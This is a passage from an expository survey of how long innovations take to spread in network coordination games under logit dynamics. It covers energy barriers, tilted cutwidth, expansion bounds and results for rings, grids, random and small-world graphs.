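and slightly below the exact expression when the peak falls between two whole numbers. The peak lies at a share of about (1−h)/2 of the population, which is the adoption threshold. Every route from nobody to everybody passes through every group size, so none avoids the peak, and a population that already has some adopters starts part of the way up or on the far side. Montanari and Saberi give (n−h)²/4 for this graph because they assign each player a fixed bias h there. Replacing it by h(n−1) gives the expression above.

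The next table follows the cut minus the bias for 100 players with a payoff gain of 1.

| Players on + | Ring, two neighbours each | Complete graph |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 | 66 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 130 |
| 3 | 0 | 192 |
| 10 | −4.7 | 570 |
| 33 | −20 | 1,122 |
| 67 | −42.7 | 0 |
| 100 | −66.7 | −3,300 |

The barrier on the complete graph grows with n², while Ellison's count of errors grows only with n. About (1−h)n/2 players have to err in both cases, but under the logit rule an error is rarer when it loses more payoff, and on the complete graph that loss is proportional to n. It is fairer to compare the two graphs at the same error rate for a player surrounded by −. With β = 2.5 on the ring and β = 5/99 on the complete graph, such a player picks + about once in 790 revisions on both. The exponent 2βΓ* is then 6.7 on the ring and 113 on the complete graph. With the error rate held fixed, the exponent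 on the complete graph grows in proportion to n, as in Ellison's analysis.

### Traps on the way to consensus

In both of these networks the worst starting state is consensus on −, but some networks have a worse one. Suppose a group of ten players, all linked to one another, is attached by a single link to one player in a ring of 1,000, and the payoff gain is again 1. Starting from consensus on −, the ordering with the lowest energy peak converts the ring first. The energy peaks at 1.3, when the first player adopts +. By the time the whole ring is on +, the energy has fallen so far that converting the ten never raises it back to the starting level. The tilted cutwidth of the whole network is therefore only 1.3.

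But the wait is much longer than that figure implies. Once the ring is on +, the ten players are still on −, and nearly all their neighbours are one another. The energy the ring has lost does not help them switch, because players respond only to their neighbours' current choices. The ten must cross their own energy barrier, which is 10.7 even if the player linked to the ring is among the first to switch. At β = 1, exp(2 × 10.7) is almost two billion, compared with 14 for exp(2 × 1.3).

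Γ* therefore has to cover every state in which play could get stuck. Let F be the set of players still on −, and suppose everyone outside F is on +. For a player i in F, each neighbour outside F pushes toward + exactly as an extra unit of bias would. Montanari and Saberi accordingly define

h_i^F = h_i + (number of i's neighbours outside F).

The climb that remains is the tilted cutwidth of F with these larger biases, and the barrier is the largest such climb:

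Γ* = max over F of Γ(F; h^F).

The larger biases make most subsets of players easier to convert than the whole population. A subset is hard to convert only if it has many internal links and few links to the rest of the population.

### Why nobody needs to switch back

The routes considered so far are orderings, in which players only adopt. In real play, players can also return to −. Montanari and Saberi proved that allowing this does not lower the barrier, even when some players adopt to help their neighbours over the threshold and later switch back.

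Their proof rests on a property called submodularity: the more players are on +, the less energy it takes to add another. Each neighbour who moves from − to + raises a player's K by 2 and so lowers the energy cost of that player's own adoption. In symbols, if A is part of a larger group B, and player i is outside B, then

H(A ∪ {i}) − H(A) ≥ H(B ∪ {i}) − H(B).

Suppose that on some route, player j adopts and later returns to −, while every other player only adopts. Let K be j's push just before the return.

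- If K is zero or positive, returning does not lower the energy. K can only grow as others adopt, so the route is at least as low if j stays on +.
- If K is negative, it was also negative at every earlier stage, when fewer neighbours were on +. At each of those stages j's adoption kept the energy higher than it needed to be, so the route is lower if j waits.

Either change removes the detour without raising the highest point. The full proof applies the same choice to whole groups of players who return together. It also has to cover players who were on + at the start. For these, Montanari and Saberi use the fact that the starting state is the worst possible one. If some of those players could return to − and lower the population's energy, the resulting state would be an even harder start, which is a contradiction.

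Physicists had already shown for two- and three-dimensional grids that the lowest-barrier routes only add adopters, and this proof extends the result to every network. Actual play need not follow such a route at every step. In Montanari and Saberi's simulations at β = 0.75, the number of adopters rises steadily over long time scales but sometimes falls over short ones.

Submodularity also explains why Young's close-knit groups make consensus fast. If groups of at most k members are converted one after another, converting a group when others are already on + requires no higher an energy climb than converting it first. Montanari and Saberi use this to show that the barrier is at most k², whatever the population size. Unlike Young's theorem, the barrier gives the exponent of the time to full consensus, and does so only as β goes to infinity.

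### The matching lower bound

Any ordering of the players gives an upper bound on the barrier, set by the worst group in that ordering. A lower bound requires an obstacle that every ordering must cross. Montanari and Saberi build such obstacles from families of groups. Each family must contain the empty group but not the whole population, and it must contain every subgroup of each of its groups. For example, all groups of at most 30 players form such a family.

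A route from nobody to everybody has to leave the family at some step, when one more adopter turns a group S₁ inside it into a group S₂ outside it. The height of this exit is the larger of the two values of cut minus bias. Every route must climb at least as high as the lowest exit, and the best family is the one whose lowest exit is highest. This gives the tilted cut:

Δ(G; h) = max over families, min over exits, of the larger value of [cut − Σ h_i] at S₁ and S₂.

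The lower bound equals the climb of the ordering on both the ring and the complete graph. On the ring, the family containing only the empty group is enough, since every exit from it leads to a single adopter, with energy 2 − 2h. On the complete graph, the family of all groups smaller than the peak size works because every exit from it is at the peak.

That the two bounds meet on every network is the harder half of the theorem:

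Γ* = max over F of Γ(F; h^F) = max over F of Δ(F; h^F).

The proof builds the required family from the process itself. It gives each state a score proportional to the probability that play starting there has still not reached consensus after a very long time. Extra players on + can only lower the score, by the same side-by-side comparison that Young used, so the states whose score exceeds a given cut-off form a family of the required kind. Montanari and Saberi show that for some cut-off the exits from this family are high enough to account for the entire exponent. The tilted cut and the tilted cutwidth are equal for the slowest subset F but can differ for other subsets.

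### What the exponent leaves out

The theorem holds the network fixed and lets β grow, so the o(β) term absorbs any factor that depends only on the number of players, even one as large as 2^n. Montanari and Saberi warn that when Γ* stays bounded, the o(β) term can include factors that depend on n. Such factors appear explicitly in some of the proofs. One upper bound in *Convergence to Equilibrium of Logit Dynamics for Strategic Games* multiplies the exponential of the climb by n × 2^(2n+1), which is more than 10^62 for 100 players.

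The effect can be very large on the complete graph. For 100 players at the noise level used above, exp(2βΓ*) is about 10^49, while the exact expected wait, calculated by summing over group sizes, is closer to 10^23 revisions per player. The barrier is the same for every group of 33 players, so play can cross it through any of about 3 × 10^26 such groups. Either wait is too long for consensus to occur in practice. On the ring of 100 players, the formula gives 786, but the true wait is a few dozen revisions per player because the spread can begin anywhere on the ring.

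Physicists can find such factors with a method Jacquier calls the potential-theoretic approach. It requires detailed knowledge of the critical groups, those at the top of the routes with the lowest energy barrier. Nobody has that knowledge for most social networks, so the formula is more reliable for ranking networks at low noise than for predicting how many revisions a particular population will need.

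### Finding the barrier

The definition of Γ* gives no quick way to calculate it. A population of 100 has about 10^158 orderings, and the definition also takes a maximum over all subsets of players. Even the ordinary cutwidth, the special case without bias, is NP-hard to compute, so a fast method for it would also solve a large class of problems that have no known fast method. According to *On the Hardness of Order Finding and Equivalence Testing for ROABPs* (2025), it remains NP-hard even if no player has more than three neighbours. For trees, however, *Tight Approximations for Graphical House Allocation* (2023) credits Mihalis Yannakakis with an exact method whose running time grows only as n log n.

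Montanari and Saberi offer an approximation that builds an ordering out of blocks. It requires two things of the network, for some numbers L₁, L₂ and C:

- Whichever players have already adopted, the rest contain a block with a total bias between L₁ and L₂ whose conversion leaves the cut minus the bias at most L₁ higher than before.
- Every group with a total bias of at most L₂ has a cutwidth of at most C.

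One can then convert the population block by block, using a good ordering inside each block. In a game with four times the bias, the tilted cutwidth is at most C + L₁ + L₂, regardless of the number of blocks. The extra bias cancels the small rise that each block leaves behind, so the rises do not add up. To bound the tilted cutwidth of a given game, one therefore checks the two conditions with a quarter of its actual bias. Montanari and Saberi compare the result with Morris's contagion, which needs an ordering where each new player adopts as a best response. In their result, a whole block takes the place of the single player, and its members may temporarily act against their own interest.

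Finding the blocks is a matter of finding sparse cuts, that is, groups with few outside links for their size. Uriel Feige and Robert Krauthgamer had an efficient method for finding a nearly sparsest cut among groups of a given size, and Montanari and Saberi adapt it to produce a whole ordering in polynomial time. With L = L₁ + L₂ + C, every group S_t along this ordering has a cut of order at most

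(total bias of S_t) × log² n + L × log n.

This guarantee is weak because the energy depends on the cut minus the bias, and the first term allows the cut to exceed the bias by a factor of order log² n, which is about 48 for 1,000 players. The ordering is sure to have a low barrier only if the game's bias is larger by such a factor.

*Greedy Region Growing* (Anand, 2026) improves on this for the ordinary cutwidth. It gives a polynomial-time method that finds an ordering whose cutwidth is within a factor of order log n of the minimum. The method solves a linear program that assigns distances between players, then repeatedly carves out the heaviest remaining ball, which bounds the cuts for every initial stretch of the ordering at once. No polynomial-time method can guarantee a constant factor if the Small Set Expansion Hypothesis is true. That hypothesis is a conjecture about how hard it is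 to detect small groups with few outside links.

Anand's result does not cover networks with a bias, and even a logarithmic factor matters because the wait grows exponentially with the barrier. If the true wait is 1,000 revisions, a barrier estimate that is seven times too high, about the natural logarithm of 1,000, gives an upper bound of 10^21. For whole families of networks, Montanari and Saberi use expansion to bound Γ* from above and below without computing it.

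## Equal degree, very different times

To separate the effect of having few neighbours from that of having local links, which Ellison's comparison could not do, suppose that everyone has four neighbours on every network and that the payoff gain is 1, so the bias adds 4/3 to each player's push toward +. The height of the climb toward consensus, the cut minus the bias, then depends on how many of a new adopter's four neighbours already play +:

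- With none, the climb rises by 8/3.
- With one, it rises by 2/3.
- With two, it falls by 4/3.

The barrier is therefore low on networks where a small group of adopters soon borders on someone with two adopting neighbours.

On the ring where each player is linked to the two nearest players on each side, this happens at once. The first adopter raises the climb to 8/3, and an adjacent second adopter raises it to 10/3. The next player along is linked to both, and each player after that is linked to the two adopters before it. The barrier is 10/3, and the hardest group is a pair with six outside links.

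On a large square grid, the third adopter still has only one neighbour on +, and the climb reaches 4. The fourth can complete a two-by-two square, which gives it two neighbours on +. Later adopters who start a new row raise the climb again, but never above 4. The hardest group has three players and eight outside links. *Metastability for Glauber dynamics on random graphs* (Dommers, den Hollander and colleagues, 2016) reports an exact formula for grids that gives the same value. In the notation used here, the formula is 4ℓ − h_i(ℓ² − ℓ + 1), where ℓ is 2/h_i rounded up to a whole number, here 2.

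A random 4-regular graph has almost no short loops, so a player who joins a connected group almost never completes a square and usually has only one neighbour in the group. A loop-free group of k players has 2k + 2 outside links, and the climb is 2 + 2k/3.

| Players on + | Ring, two neighbours each side | Square grid | Random 4-regular graph, loop-free group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
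| 2 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 2.7 | 4.7 |
| 5 | −0.7 | 3.3 | 5.3 |
| 10 | −7.3 | 0.7 | 8.7 |
| 20 | −20.7 | −8.7 | 15.3 |

The climb is the same on the grid and the random graph up to the third adopter, but it continues on the random graph. Each loop among the adopters would reduce their outside links by two, but small groups with more than one loop are very rare in a large random graph, so the number of outside links stays near twice the group's size. Loops become common only when adopters make up a fixed share of the population and their links begin to lead to other adopters. The barrier on the random graph is therefore proportional to the number of players. At low noise, the consensus time is about exp(6.7β) on the ring and exp(8β) on the grid, whatever their size, while on the random graph the exponent grows with the population.

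### The expansion lemma

Montanari and Saberi turned this kind of comparison into a lemma that bounds the barrier above and below using the ratio of a group's cut to its size.

The upper bound applies when the network has groups with small cuts at every scale. Suppose that no player has more than a fixed number of neighbours, and that there are constants α and γ, with γ below 1, such that every set U of players contains, for each size k up to the size of U, a group of k players with at most

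α × k^γ

links to the rest of U. Then Γ* is at most a constant that depends on α, γ, the bias and the largest degree, but not on the population. A square of k players on the grid, for example, has 4√k outside links, so γ is 1/2. The bias of a group grows in proportion to k, and k eventually outgrows any lower power of k. Beyond some size, each block therefore pays for itself, and play can convert the population block by block without climbing higher.

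The condition must hold for every set U because the last players still on − may be a group like the ten mutually linked players attached to a ring.

The lower bound uses such a group. Let U be a set of players, each with at most M neighbours outside U. Suppose that every group of up to a share δ of U has at least λ links per member to the rest of U. Then

Γ* ≥ (λ − h × d_max − M) × δ|U|,

where d_max is the largest degree and δ|U| is rounded down to a whole number. To see why, put everyone outside U on +, which can only make conversion easier. Each member of U then has a bias of at most h × d_max, plus at most M from neighbours outside U. Every route to consensus must at some moment have exactly δ|U| members of U on +. At that moment the cut is at least λ per member, and the bias offsets at most h × d_max + M of it.

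For a random regular graph, U can be the whole population, so M is 0. Small enough groups in a random graph of degree d have nearly d − 2 outside links per member. With d = 4 and g = 1, the bracket is close to 2 − 4/3 = 2/3, the slope in the table above. In the full version of the paper, Montanari and Saberi state the condition as a bias per player below d − 2, or a payoff gain below 2 when d = 4. Young's close-knit condition fails in the same range on loop-free networks of degree four, and here the barrier grows with the population.

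### Consensus time by type of network

Montanari and Saberi apply the lemma to several standard models of social networks.

In a bounded-range network, each player has a position in D-dimensional space, links join only players within a fixed distance of each other, and a cube of volume v holds at most 2v players. Rings and grids are examples, but the positions can also be irregular. A random graph with a fixed degree sequence is drawn at random from the graphs in which each player has a prescribed number of neighbours. In a preferential-attachment network, players arrive one by one and link more often to players who already have many links, which produces a few hubs. A small-world network is a D-dimensional grid in which each player also draws m long-range links, choosing a player at distance s with probability proportional to 1/s^r. When r is 0, distance has no effect on the choice, and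 when r is large, almost all of these links are short.

| Network | Energy barrier Γ* for n players | Bias for which the result holds |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded range, any dimension | below a constant | any positive bias |
| Random regular, degree d ≥ 3 | at least proportional to n | below d − 2 per player |
| Random with fixed degrees, minimum 3 | at least proportional to n | small enough |
| Preferential attachment, minimum degree 2 | at least proportional to n | small enough |
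| Small world, r < D | at least proportional to n | small enough |
| Small world, r ≥ D | at least of order log n / log log n | at most m − D − 5/2 per player |

The bounded-range result was the hardest to prove because it requires a group with few outside links in every possible remainder of the network. Montanari and Saberi divide the space into large cubes and take the cube whose players have the most total bias. For each distance up to the cube's side length, they form a group from the players in the cube and everyone within that distance of it. The surrounding cubes cannot have much more bias than the central one, so these groups cut few links on average, and at least one must cut few links relative to its bias. Larger cubes make this ratio as small as necessary. The argument uses the number of neighbours only as a fixed upper limit.

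These results are the opposite of what epidemic models predict. One contact can be enough for infection, so in those models an innovation spreads fastest on random networks and networks with hubs. In a coordination game, a player needs several neighbours to adopt first, and a hub needs many. Montanari and Saberi conclude that hubs slow the spread. Their theorem supports this only indirectly. Preferential-attachment networks have hubs but are also expanders, and random regular graphs, which have no hubs, are just as slow in this classification.

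### Small worlds and dense pockets

In a small-world network, r changes the length of the links but not their number. A player has 2D grid links and, on average, 2m long-range links, counting those drawn by others. Montanari and Saberi simulated consensus times while varying only r:

| | One dimension | Two dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Players | 1,000 | 2,500 (50 by 50) |
| Long-range links drawn per player | 3 | 3 |
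| Average number of neighbours | 8 | 10 |
| Bias h | 0.5 (g = 2) | 0.5 (g = 2) |
| Precision β | 1.3, 1.4, 1.5 | 0.65, 0.70, 0.75 |
| Range of r | about 0.8 to 2.4 | about 1.5 to 5 |

In both cases the time rose sharply as r fell, most sharply when r dropped below D. It also rose with β at every r. The theorem describes the limit of large β, but the pattern already appears at β near 1.

The jump at r = D agrees with a result of Flaxman (2007), who proved in *Expansion and Lack Thereof in Randomly Perturbed Graphs* that Jon Kleinberg's small-world graph stops being an expander exactly at r = D. This is also the value at which people who know only their own contacts can pass a message along a short path. When r < D, the long-range links are so scattered that every large group has many links to outsiders, and the lower bound of the lemma applies to the whole population.

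At r ≥ D, consensus spreads much as it does on a grid, until only a few pockets of players have not switched. By chance, some small cubes of players have drawn all their long-range links among themselves, and nobody outside has drawn a link into them. If the links inside such a cube form an expander, the switch by everyone else has little effect on its members, because only their grid links lead outside. Montanari and Saberi estimate the probability of this for a cube of a given size, compare it with the number of cubes in the network, and find that large populations almost certainly contain such pockets, with about log n / log log n players each.

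This quantity grows very slowly, from 3.6 for a thousand players to 6.8 for a billion. For r ≥ D, the theorem gives only a lower bound, so it does not exclude a higher barrier from some other source. If only 90% of players need to agree, for example, the pockets no longer matter and the lower bound falls to a constant, while the results for the other networks stay the same. The simulations could not have tested the pocket result because its condition on the bias requires at least four long-range links per player in one dimension and five in two, and the simulated players drew three.

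Long links can also speed up adoption. *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions* (2018) reaches this conclusion for the same four-neighbour ring, starting with a few adjacent adopters and letting players sometimes adopt below their threshold.

### Many neighbours without a growing wait

Conversely, players can have many neighbours on a network where the wait does not grow with the population. The next table compares four networks at g = 1. Each has about a million players, and every player has 20 neighbours.

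| Network, 20 neighbours each | Energy barrier Γ* | If the population doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Ring, ten neighbours each side | 51 | same |
| Separate groups of 21, everyone in a group linked | 51 | same |
| Hypercube | about 7,300 | about 1.5 times as high, with one more neighbour each |
| Random 20-regular graph | between 0.8 and 2.3 million | about doubles |

The ring and the separate groups have the same barrier because in both networks the first seven adopters are all linked to one another, and the cut minus the bias peaks at the seventh, at 7 × (20 × 2/3 + 1 − 7), or 51.3. After that, + spreads through the rest of a separate group and stops, while on the ring it continues around the circle.

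When groups are separate, full consensus requires each group to convert through its own errors. If each group's wait is random and memoryless, the slowest of 50,000 groups takes about eleven times as long as the average one. This factor grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, and it is part of the o(β) term in the barrier formula.

A barrier of 51 still means a very long wait unless players make many mistakes, because the wait on these networks grows exponentially with the degree. But the wait is the same for a thousand players as for a billion.

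In the hypercube, each player has a label of 20 binary digits, and two players are neighbours if their labels differ in exactly one digit. The groups with the fewest outside links for their size are smaller hypercubes. In a smaller hypercube of 2^a players, all labels match in 20 − a digits, and each member has 20 − a outside links. The bias is 6.7 per player, so such a group playing + has lower energy than consensus on − only if a is at least 14, which means at least 16,384 players. Dommers and colleagues report Oliver Jovanovski's formula for the exact barrier.

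For the random graph, the lower figure comes from a counting argument that Dommers and colleagues use. For each group size and cut, they calculate the average number of such groups in a random graph. Where that average is exponentially small in the population, a large random graph almost certainly contains no such group. This gives a minimum cut for every group size, and every route to consensus passes through all sizes. The upper figure is the climb when players adopt in arbitrary order.

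### What the degree does change

Adoption in arbitrary order also shows what role the degree plays. Let a randomly chosen share x of the n players be on +, in a network where everyone has d neighbours. About dnx(1−x) links then leave the group, and its total bias is hdnx. The difference, dnx(1 − h − x), is largest when x is (1−h)/2, the adoption threshold. On a large network the barrier is therefore at most about

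(1−h)² × dn/4.

The degree sets this upper limit on the barrier, and the network's expansion determines what fraction of the limit the barrier reaches. The barrier equals the limit on the complete graph, but is about 0.002% of it on a ring of a million players with 20 neighbours each.

Dommers (2014), in *Metastability of the Ising model on random regular graphs at zero temperature*, proved that random regular graphs come close to the ceiling when the degree is high and the bias is small. For random graphs of degree r ≥ 3, with a bias per player below a small constant times √r, the time from consensus on − to consensus on + is

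exp(β × (r/2 + O(√r)) × n)

as noise vanishes, where n is large but fixed. Since the time is also exp(2βΓ*), this puts the barrier near rn/4, which is the ceiling without bias. Dommers's players follow a slightly different rule, in which they always accept a change that lowers the energy, but at low noise the exponent is the same as under logit.

His lower bound uses the fact that every route passes through a state with half the players on +. A member of a random half has r/2 neighbours in the other half on average, and choosing the half carefully reduces this average only slightly. Noga Alon had shown that a half can always be chosen to lower it by a fixed multiple of √r, and Béla Bollobás had shown that, in a random graph, groups of up to half the players almost certainly have at least r/2 − 0.83√r outside links per member. Hence the energy at the halfway point is at least (r/2 − 0.83√r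 − h_i) × n above that of consensus on −.

For the upper bound, Dommers starts with the half of the players that has the fewest links to the other half and constructs a route from it to each consensus. He shows that any smaller group can be reduced to one of lower energy by first removing a limited number of players, which raises the energy, and then removing others without raising it. He uses the same reasoning to show that, for r ≥ 6, consensus on − is the hardest state to leave. He expects this to hold for smaller degrees too, but his constants are not sharp enough to prove it.

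The correction of order √r matters a great deal at low degree. With a bias close to zero, the barrier per player lies between these limits:

| Degree | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.22 | 1 |
| 20 | 3.1 | 5 |
| 100 | 20.8 | 25 |

The upper limits use the later result of Dommers and colleagues, whose route in arbitrary order removes the √r correction from that side.

A larger bias further weakens the guarantee for sparse graphs. For degree four and g = 1, the counting argument guarantees a barrier of about 0.0002 per player, while the ceiling is 0.44. The guaranteed barrier comes from groups of about 0.3% of the population, because larger groups can have so few outside links per member that the bias outweighs them. The guarantee therefore exceeds the grid's barrier of 4 only above about 20,000 players, though the true barrier may exceed it with far fewer. With g = 0.1, the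 guarantee is about 0.14 per player, or nearly 1,400 for 10,000 players, compared with a barrier of 22.9 on a grid of any size.

The factor r in Dommers's exponent partly reflects the logit rule, under which players with more neighbours err less often. Suppose β is lower for higher degrees, so that a player surrounded by − always errs at the same rate ε. Then ε is about exp(−2βr(1−h)). Substituting this into the ceiling gives a time of

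(1/ε)^((1−h)n/4),

in which the degree no longer appears. The formula for the complete graph reduces to the same expression. At equal error rates, a random graph in which everyone has a few hundred neighbours is about as slow as a network in which everyone meets everyone.

### Later results on random graphs

Dommers and colleagues extended the analysis to random graphs with unequal degrees, provided that everyone has at least three neighbours and the average degree is finite. Every player in their model has the same bias. To derive their upper bound, they use a path that converts players from lowest degree to highest, because a player with few links adds as much bias as a hub but fewer links to the cut.

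The groups at the top of the climb contain a fixed share of the population, which the paper attributes to these graphs being expanders. As noise vanishes, the waiting time divided by its average approaches an exponential distribution, under a condition the paper verifies for small bias. In this limit, a population that has waited a long time is therefore no closer to switching than one that has just begun.

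They conjecture that the barrier per player settles to a single number as the population grows, but they could not prove it. They did prove that its eventual upper and lower limits are positive and finite, and that each takes the same value for almost every random graph. For dense random graphs, in which each pair of players is linked with the same probability and the average degree grows without limit, they found that the exact leading term of the barrier is a quarter of the number of players times the average degree. This is again the ceiling, since a fixed bias per player becomes negligible as the degree grows.

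Jacquier (2025), in *Estimate of the exit time for the Long Range Ising model*, lets players on a random regular graph also respond to more distant players, whose influence fades with distance. The barrier still grows in proportion to the population. But when influence falls with each step by a factor equal to the degree r, the lower estimate of the barrier grows linearly with r and the upper estimate quadratically, so the effect of the degree is known less precisely than when players respond only to their neighbours.

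Other work keeps the noise fixed and lets the population grow. *Glauber dynamics for Ising models on random regular graphs* (2019) identifies the critical bias in a version of the model that averages over the random links. For dense random graphs with unequal link probabilities, *Metastability of Glauber dynamics with inhomogeneous coupling disorder* (2022) proves that if the averaged model has a long-lived wrong convention, almost every large network does too.

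Play on random regular graphs can settle on a convention quickly, even though it is slow to leave one. *Rapid phase ordering for Ising and Potts dynamics on random regular graphs* (2025) studies logit play without bias at low noise. If + leads by a fixed margin at the start, play settles near its usual pattern around + within about log n revisions per player. Moving to the other convention still takes exponentially long. *Improved rapid phase ordering for Ising dynamics on random regular graphs* (2026) extends the result to noisier play, with β of order 1/d, and describes concurrent work that needs a lead of only 2β in the average of the x_i. Any group has many links to the rest of the population, which hold + back while few people play it and spread it quickly once it is ahead.

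### Other error rules and simultaneous revision

Most of these results assume the logit rule or a close relative, and players who revise one at a time. Uniform errors and simultaneous revision generally leave no energy function from which to calculate a barrier. Montanari and Saberi therefore prove separate results for any rule with two properties:

- A player is never less likely to pick + for having more neighbours on it.
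- When − is the better reply, the player picks + with probability at most exp(−2β).

This description fits uniform errors and the original models of Kandori, Mailath and Rob and of Ellison, in which all players revise at the same time.

On a grid of any fixed dimension, the consensus time under every such rule is at most exp(cβ), where c does not depend on the population. The proof compares the grid with isolated patches, as Young's proof does.

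For slow consensus they need a stronger kind of expansion. Vertex expansion counts the different outsiders who have a link to a group, per member of the group, where the cut counts links. If everyone has d neighbours and every group of up to some fixed share of the population has a vertex expansion of at least λ, the consensus time is at least exponential in βn, provided that

λ > 3d/4 + h_i/2.

The proof follows only the number of players on +, and ignores where they are.

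Montanari and Saberi remark that random regular graphs satisfy this condition when the bias is small enough. That is true only if the degree is high enough as well. A connected group of k players has at most (d−2)k + 2 outside neighbours, so for large groups λ cannot exceed d − 2 by any fixed amount. The condition then requires

d × (1 − 2h) > 8.

Each player must have at least nine neighbours even with almost no bias, and at least 25 with g = 1, so the random 4-regular graph never meets this condition. Under uniform errors, fast consensus is proved for the four-neighbour ring and grid, but this result does not show that consensus is slow on the random 4-regular graph.

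Every player has ten neighbours on both a five-dimensional grid and a random 10-regular graph. For payoff gains below about 0.22, consensus time on the grid stays below a bound that does not depend on the number of players, while on the random graph it grows exponentially with that number. This holds for both uniform and logit errors, and whether players revise in turn or together.

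## The view that bias and noise matter more than the network

The exponential waits on random graphs occur only when the bias is small. Large groups on these graphs have many outside links, but a strong enough bias outweighs them and removes the barrier. Peyton Young and Gabriel Kreindler concluded that the payoff gain and the frequency of errors can matter more than the shape of the network. When both are large enough, + takes over within a few dozen revisions per player on any network.

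### What bias does on a grid

Suppose first that neither strategy has an advantage, so h = 0. Two results, both in Gheissari and Sly (2026), in *Rapid phase ordering of Ising dynamics on Z^2*, describe how long play then takes to mix on a d-dimensional grid of n players. When noise is above a critical level, mixing takes about log n revisions per player. When noise is below it, mixing takes

exp(Θ(n^((d−1)/d))),

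where Θ means "in proportion to, up to constant factors". The exponent grows like √n on a square grid and like n^(2/3) in three dimensions. On the square grid the critical β is about 0.44, at which a player whose four neighbours are all on − still picks + about 3% of the time.

Mixing is slow because the two conventions are equally probable in the long run, so play needs time to cross from one to the other. On the way it passes through a state with half the players on +, and on a square grid the cut of any such state is at least 2√n. The energy barrier on a 100 by 100 grid is therefore at least 200.

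The slow step is crossing from one consensus to the other. Gheissari and Sinclair (2021), in *Low-temperature Ising dynamics with random initializations*, start play from consensus on + or consensus on −, chosen by a fair coin. On a square grid, play then gets close to its long-run distribution in a time, measured in revisions per player, that grows more slowly than any power of n. Other starting states can take much longer. If a broad strip of − lies between two regions of +, each player along the straight border has three of four neighbours on their own side, so nobody gains by switching. Gheissari and Sinclair expect the corresponding state in three or more dimensions to last exponentially long.

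Any positive bias makes the barrier on a large grid constant. A square of s by s adopters has 4s outside links and a total bias of 4hs², so the climb is

4s − 4hs².

The climb reaches its maximum height of 1/h when the cluster's side is 1/(2h), and returns to zero when the side is 1/h. Physicists call the cluster at the peak the critical cluster and the process nucleation. A smaller cluster usually shrinks, because a new row of s players adds two links to the border and gains only 4hs from the bias. Beyond a side of 1/(2h), the gain from the bias exceeds the two added links, and the cluster usually grows until it covers the grid.

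The critical cluster is larger when the gain is smaller. The table uses the exact formula for grids that Dommers and colleagues report.

| Payoff gain g | Players in the critical cluster | Energy barrier Γ* | Population at which the barrier stops growing (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 7 | 6.4 | 25 |
| 0.2 | 31 | 12.7 | 120 |
| 0.1 | 111 | 22.9 | 440 |
| 0.05 | 421 | 42.9 | 1,700 |
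| 0.01 | 10,101 | 203 | 40,000 |

Halving a small gain roughly doubles the barrier, which at low noise squares the waiting time. The last column matters because a cluster on a small grid can wrap around the grid before it reaches the critical size. On a 100 by 100 grid, a gain of 1% lowers the barrier only from about 200 to about 150. For gains this small, a population of 10,000 behaves much as it would with no bias.

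The same calculation works in d dimensions. A cube of adopters with side s has 2d × s^(d−1) outside links and a total bias of 2dh × s^d, so the climb peaks at a side of (d−1)/(dh) and a height of about

2 × ((d−1)/(dh))^(d−1).

With g = 0.1, the height is 21 in two dimensions and about 390 in three. The critical cube in three dimensions has about 2,700 players. Montanari and Saberi prove an upper bound of the same order, up to a factor of log(1/h), for all networks whose links are short in d-dimensional space.

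Bias also breaks up strips. Without it, the first player to switch at a straight border raises the climb by 2, the players next along the row switch without raising it further, and the border wanders at random. With a bias, one error lets a whole row switch to +, as it does beside a rectangle of adopters, so the border advances steadily into the − side.

### Large steps and small steps

In *The Dynamics of Social Innovation*, Young simulated how the payoff gain affects the spread of +. His players sat on a square grid, started on − and followed the logit rule, with noise set so that a player surrounded by − chose + in 1.8% of revisions. Reaching a 99% share of + took many thousands of revisions per player when the gain was small, but fewer than 20 when it was above 1.

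At a gain of 1, nearly everyone on the grid adopted + within 25 revisions per player, even though a player whose neighbours all stay on − tries + only about once in 56 revisions. The same was true of a ring with two neighbours on each side. A few early adopters are enough, because their neighbours then switch far more readily than they would alone.

Young drew a prediction about social change from these waits. Suppose that innovations arrive one after another, each improving payoffs by a share g, and that each starts to spread when the last has reached 99%. If T(g) is the time one of them takes, payoffs grow at an average rate of

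(1 + g)^(1/T(g)) − 1

per revision period. In his simulations on a 30 by 30 grid, average growth of 1% required steps of at least 40%, and growth of 3% required steps of at least 80%. These figures correspond to waits of about 34 and 20 periods. A sequence of small improvements takes much longer than one large improvement of the same total size, because each small one needs a large critical cluster of its own. Young therefore expects institutions to change in bursts. The particular percentages depend on the grid and on the noise level he chose.

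### When one adopting neighbour is enough

Bias can also be so strong that the network no longer affects whether the wait grows with the population. Let D be the largest number of neighbours any player has. If g is greater than D − 2, the adoption threshold is below 1/D, so one adopting neighbour is enough to meet every player's threshold. Young proved that + then spreads quickly on every network where each player has between 1 and D neighbours.

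The first adopters could still switch back before anyone joins them, so Young's proof again uses groups that are close-knit enough to hold on to +. A group of m players joined as a tree, that is, without closed loops, meets his close-knit condition if

(2 + g)(1 − 1/m) > D.

When the gain g exceeds D − 2, a tree of some finite number m of players satisfies this condition. With D = 4, a gain of 3 requires six players and a gain of 2.5 requires ten. Any linked pair is enough when the gain exceeds 2D − 2, which is 6 here. Every player in a large connected network belongs to such a tree, so every neighbourhood can convert on its own in a time that does not depend on population size.

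The same is true of the energy barrier. On a connected network where everyone has d neighbours, the first adopter raises the energy by d(1−h), or 2d/(2+g). If g is above d − 2, each later adoption next to an existing adopter lowers the energy, so the barrier is 2d/(2+g), which is less than 2, however the links are arranged.

Young's condition turns out to be the exact opposite of the one under which Montanari and Saberi proved that random regular graphs are slow. Their condition was a bias per player below k − 2, where k is everyone's number of neighbours. Since that bias is hk, the condition becomes

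gk/(2+g) < k − 2
gk < (k − 2)(2 + g) = gk + 2k − 4 − 2g
g < k − 2.

On a random k-regular graph, the low-noise barrier therefore grows in proportion to the population when g is below k − 2, and it stays below 2 when g is above k − 2. No condition on the degree and the gain alone could guarantee fast spread on every network with a smaller gain than Young's. However, the barrier grows slowly when g is just below k − 2. With four neighbours and a gain of 1.9, each player added to a loop-free group raises it by only 0.05, so a substantial barrier needs hundreds of players.

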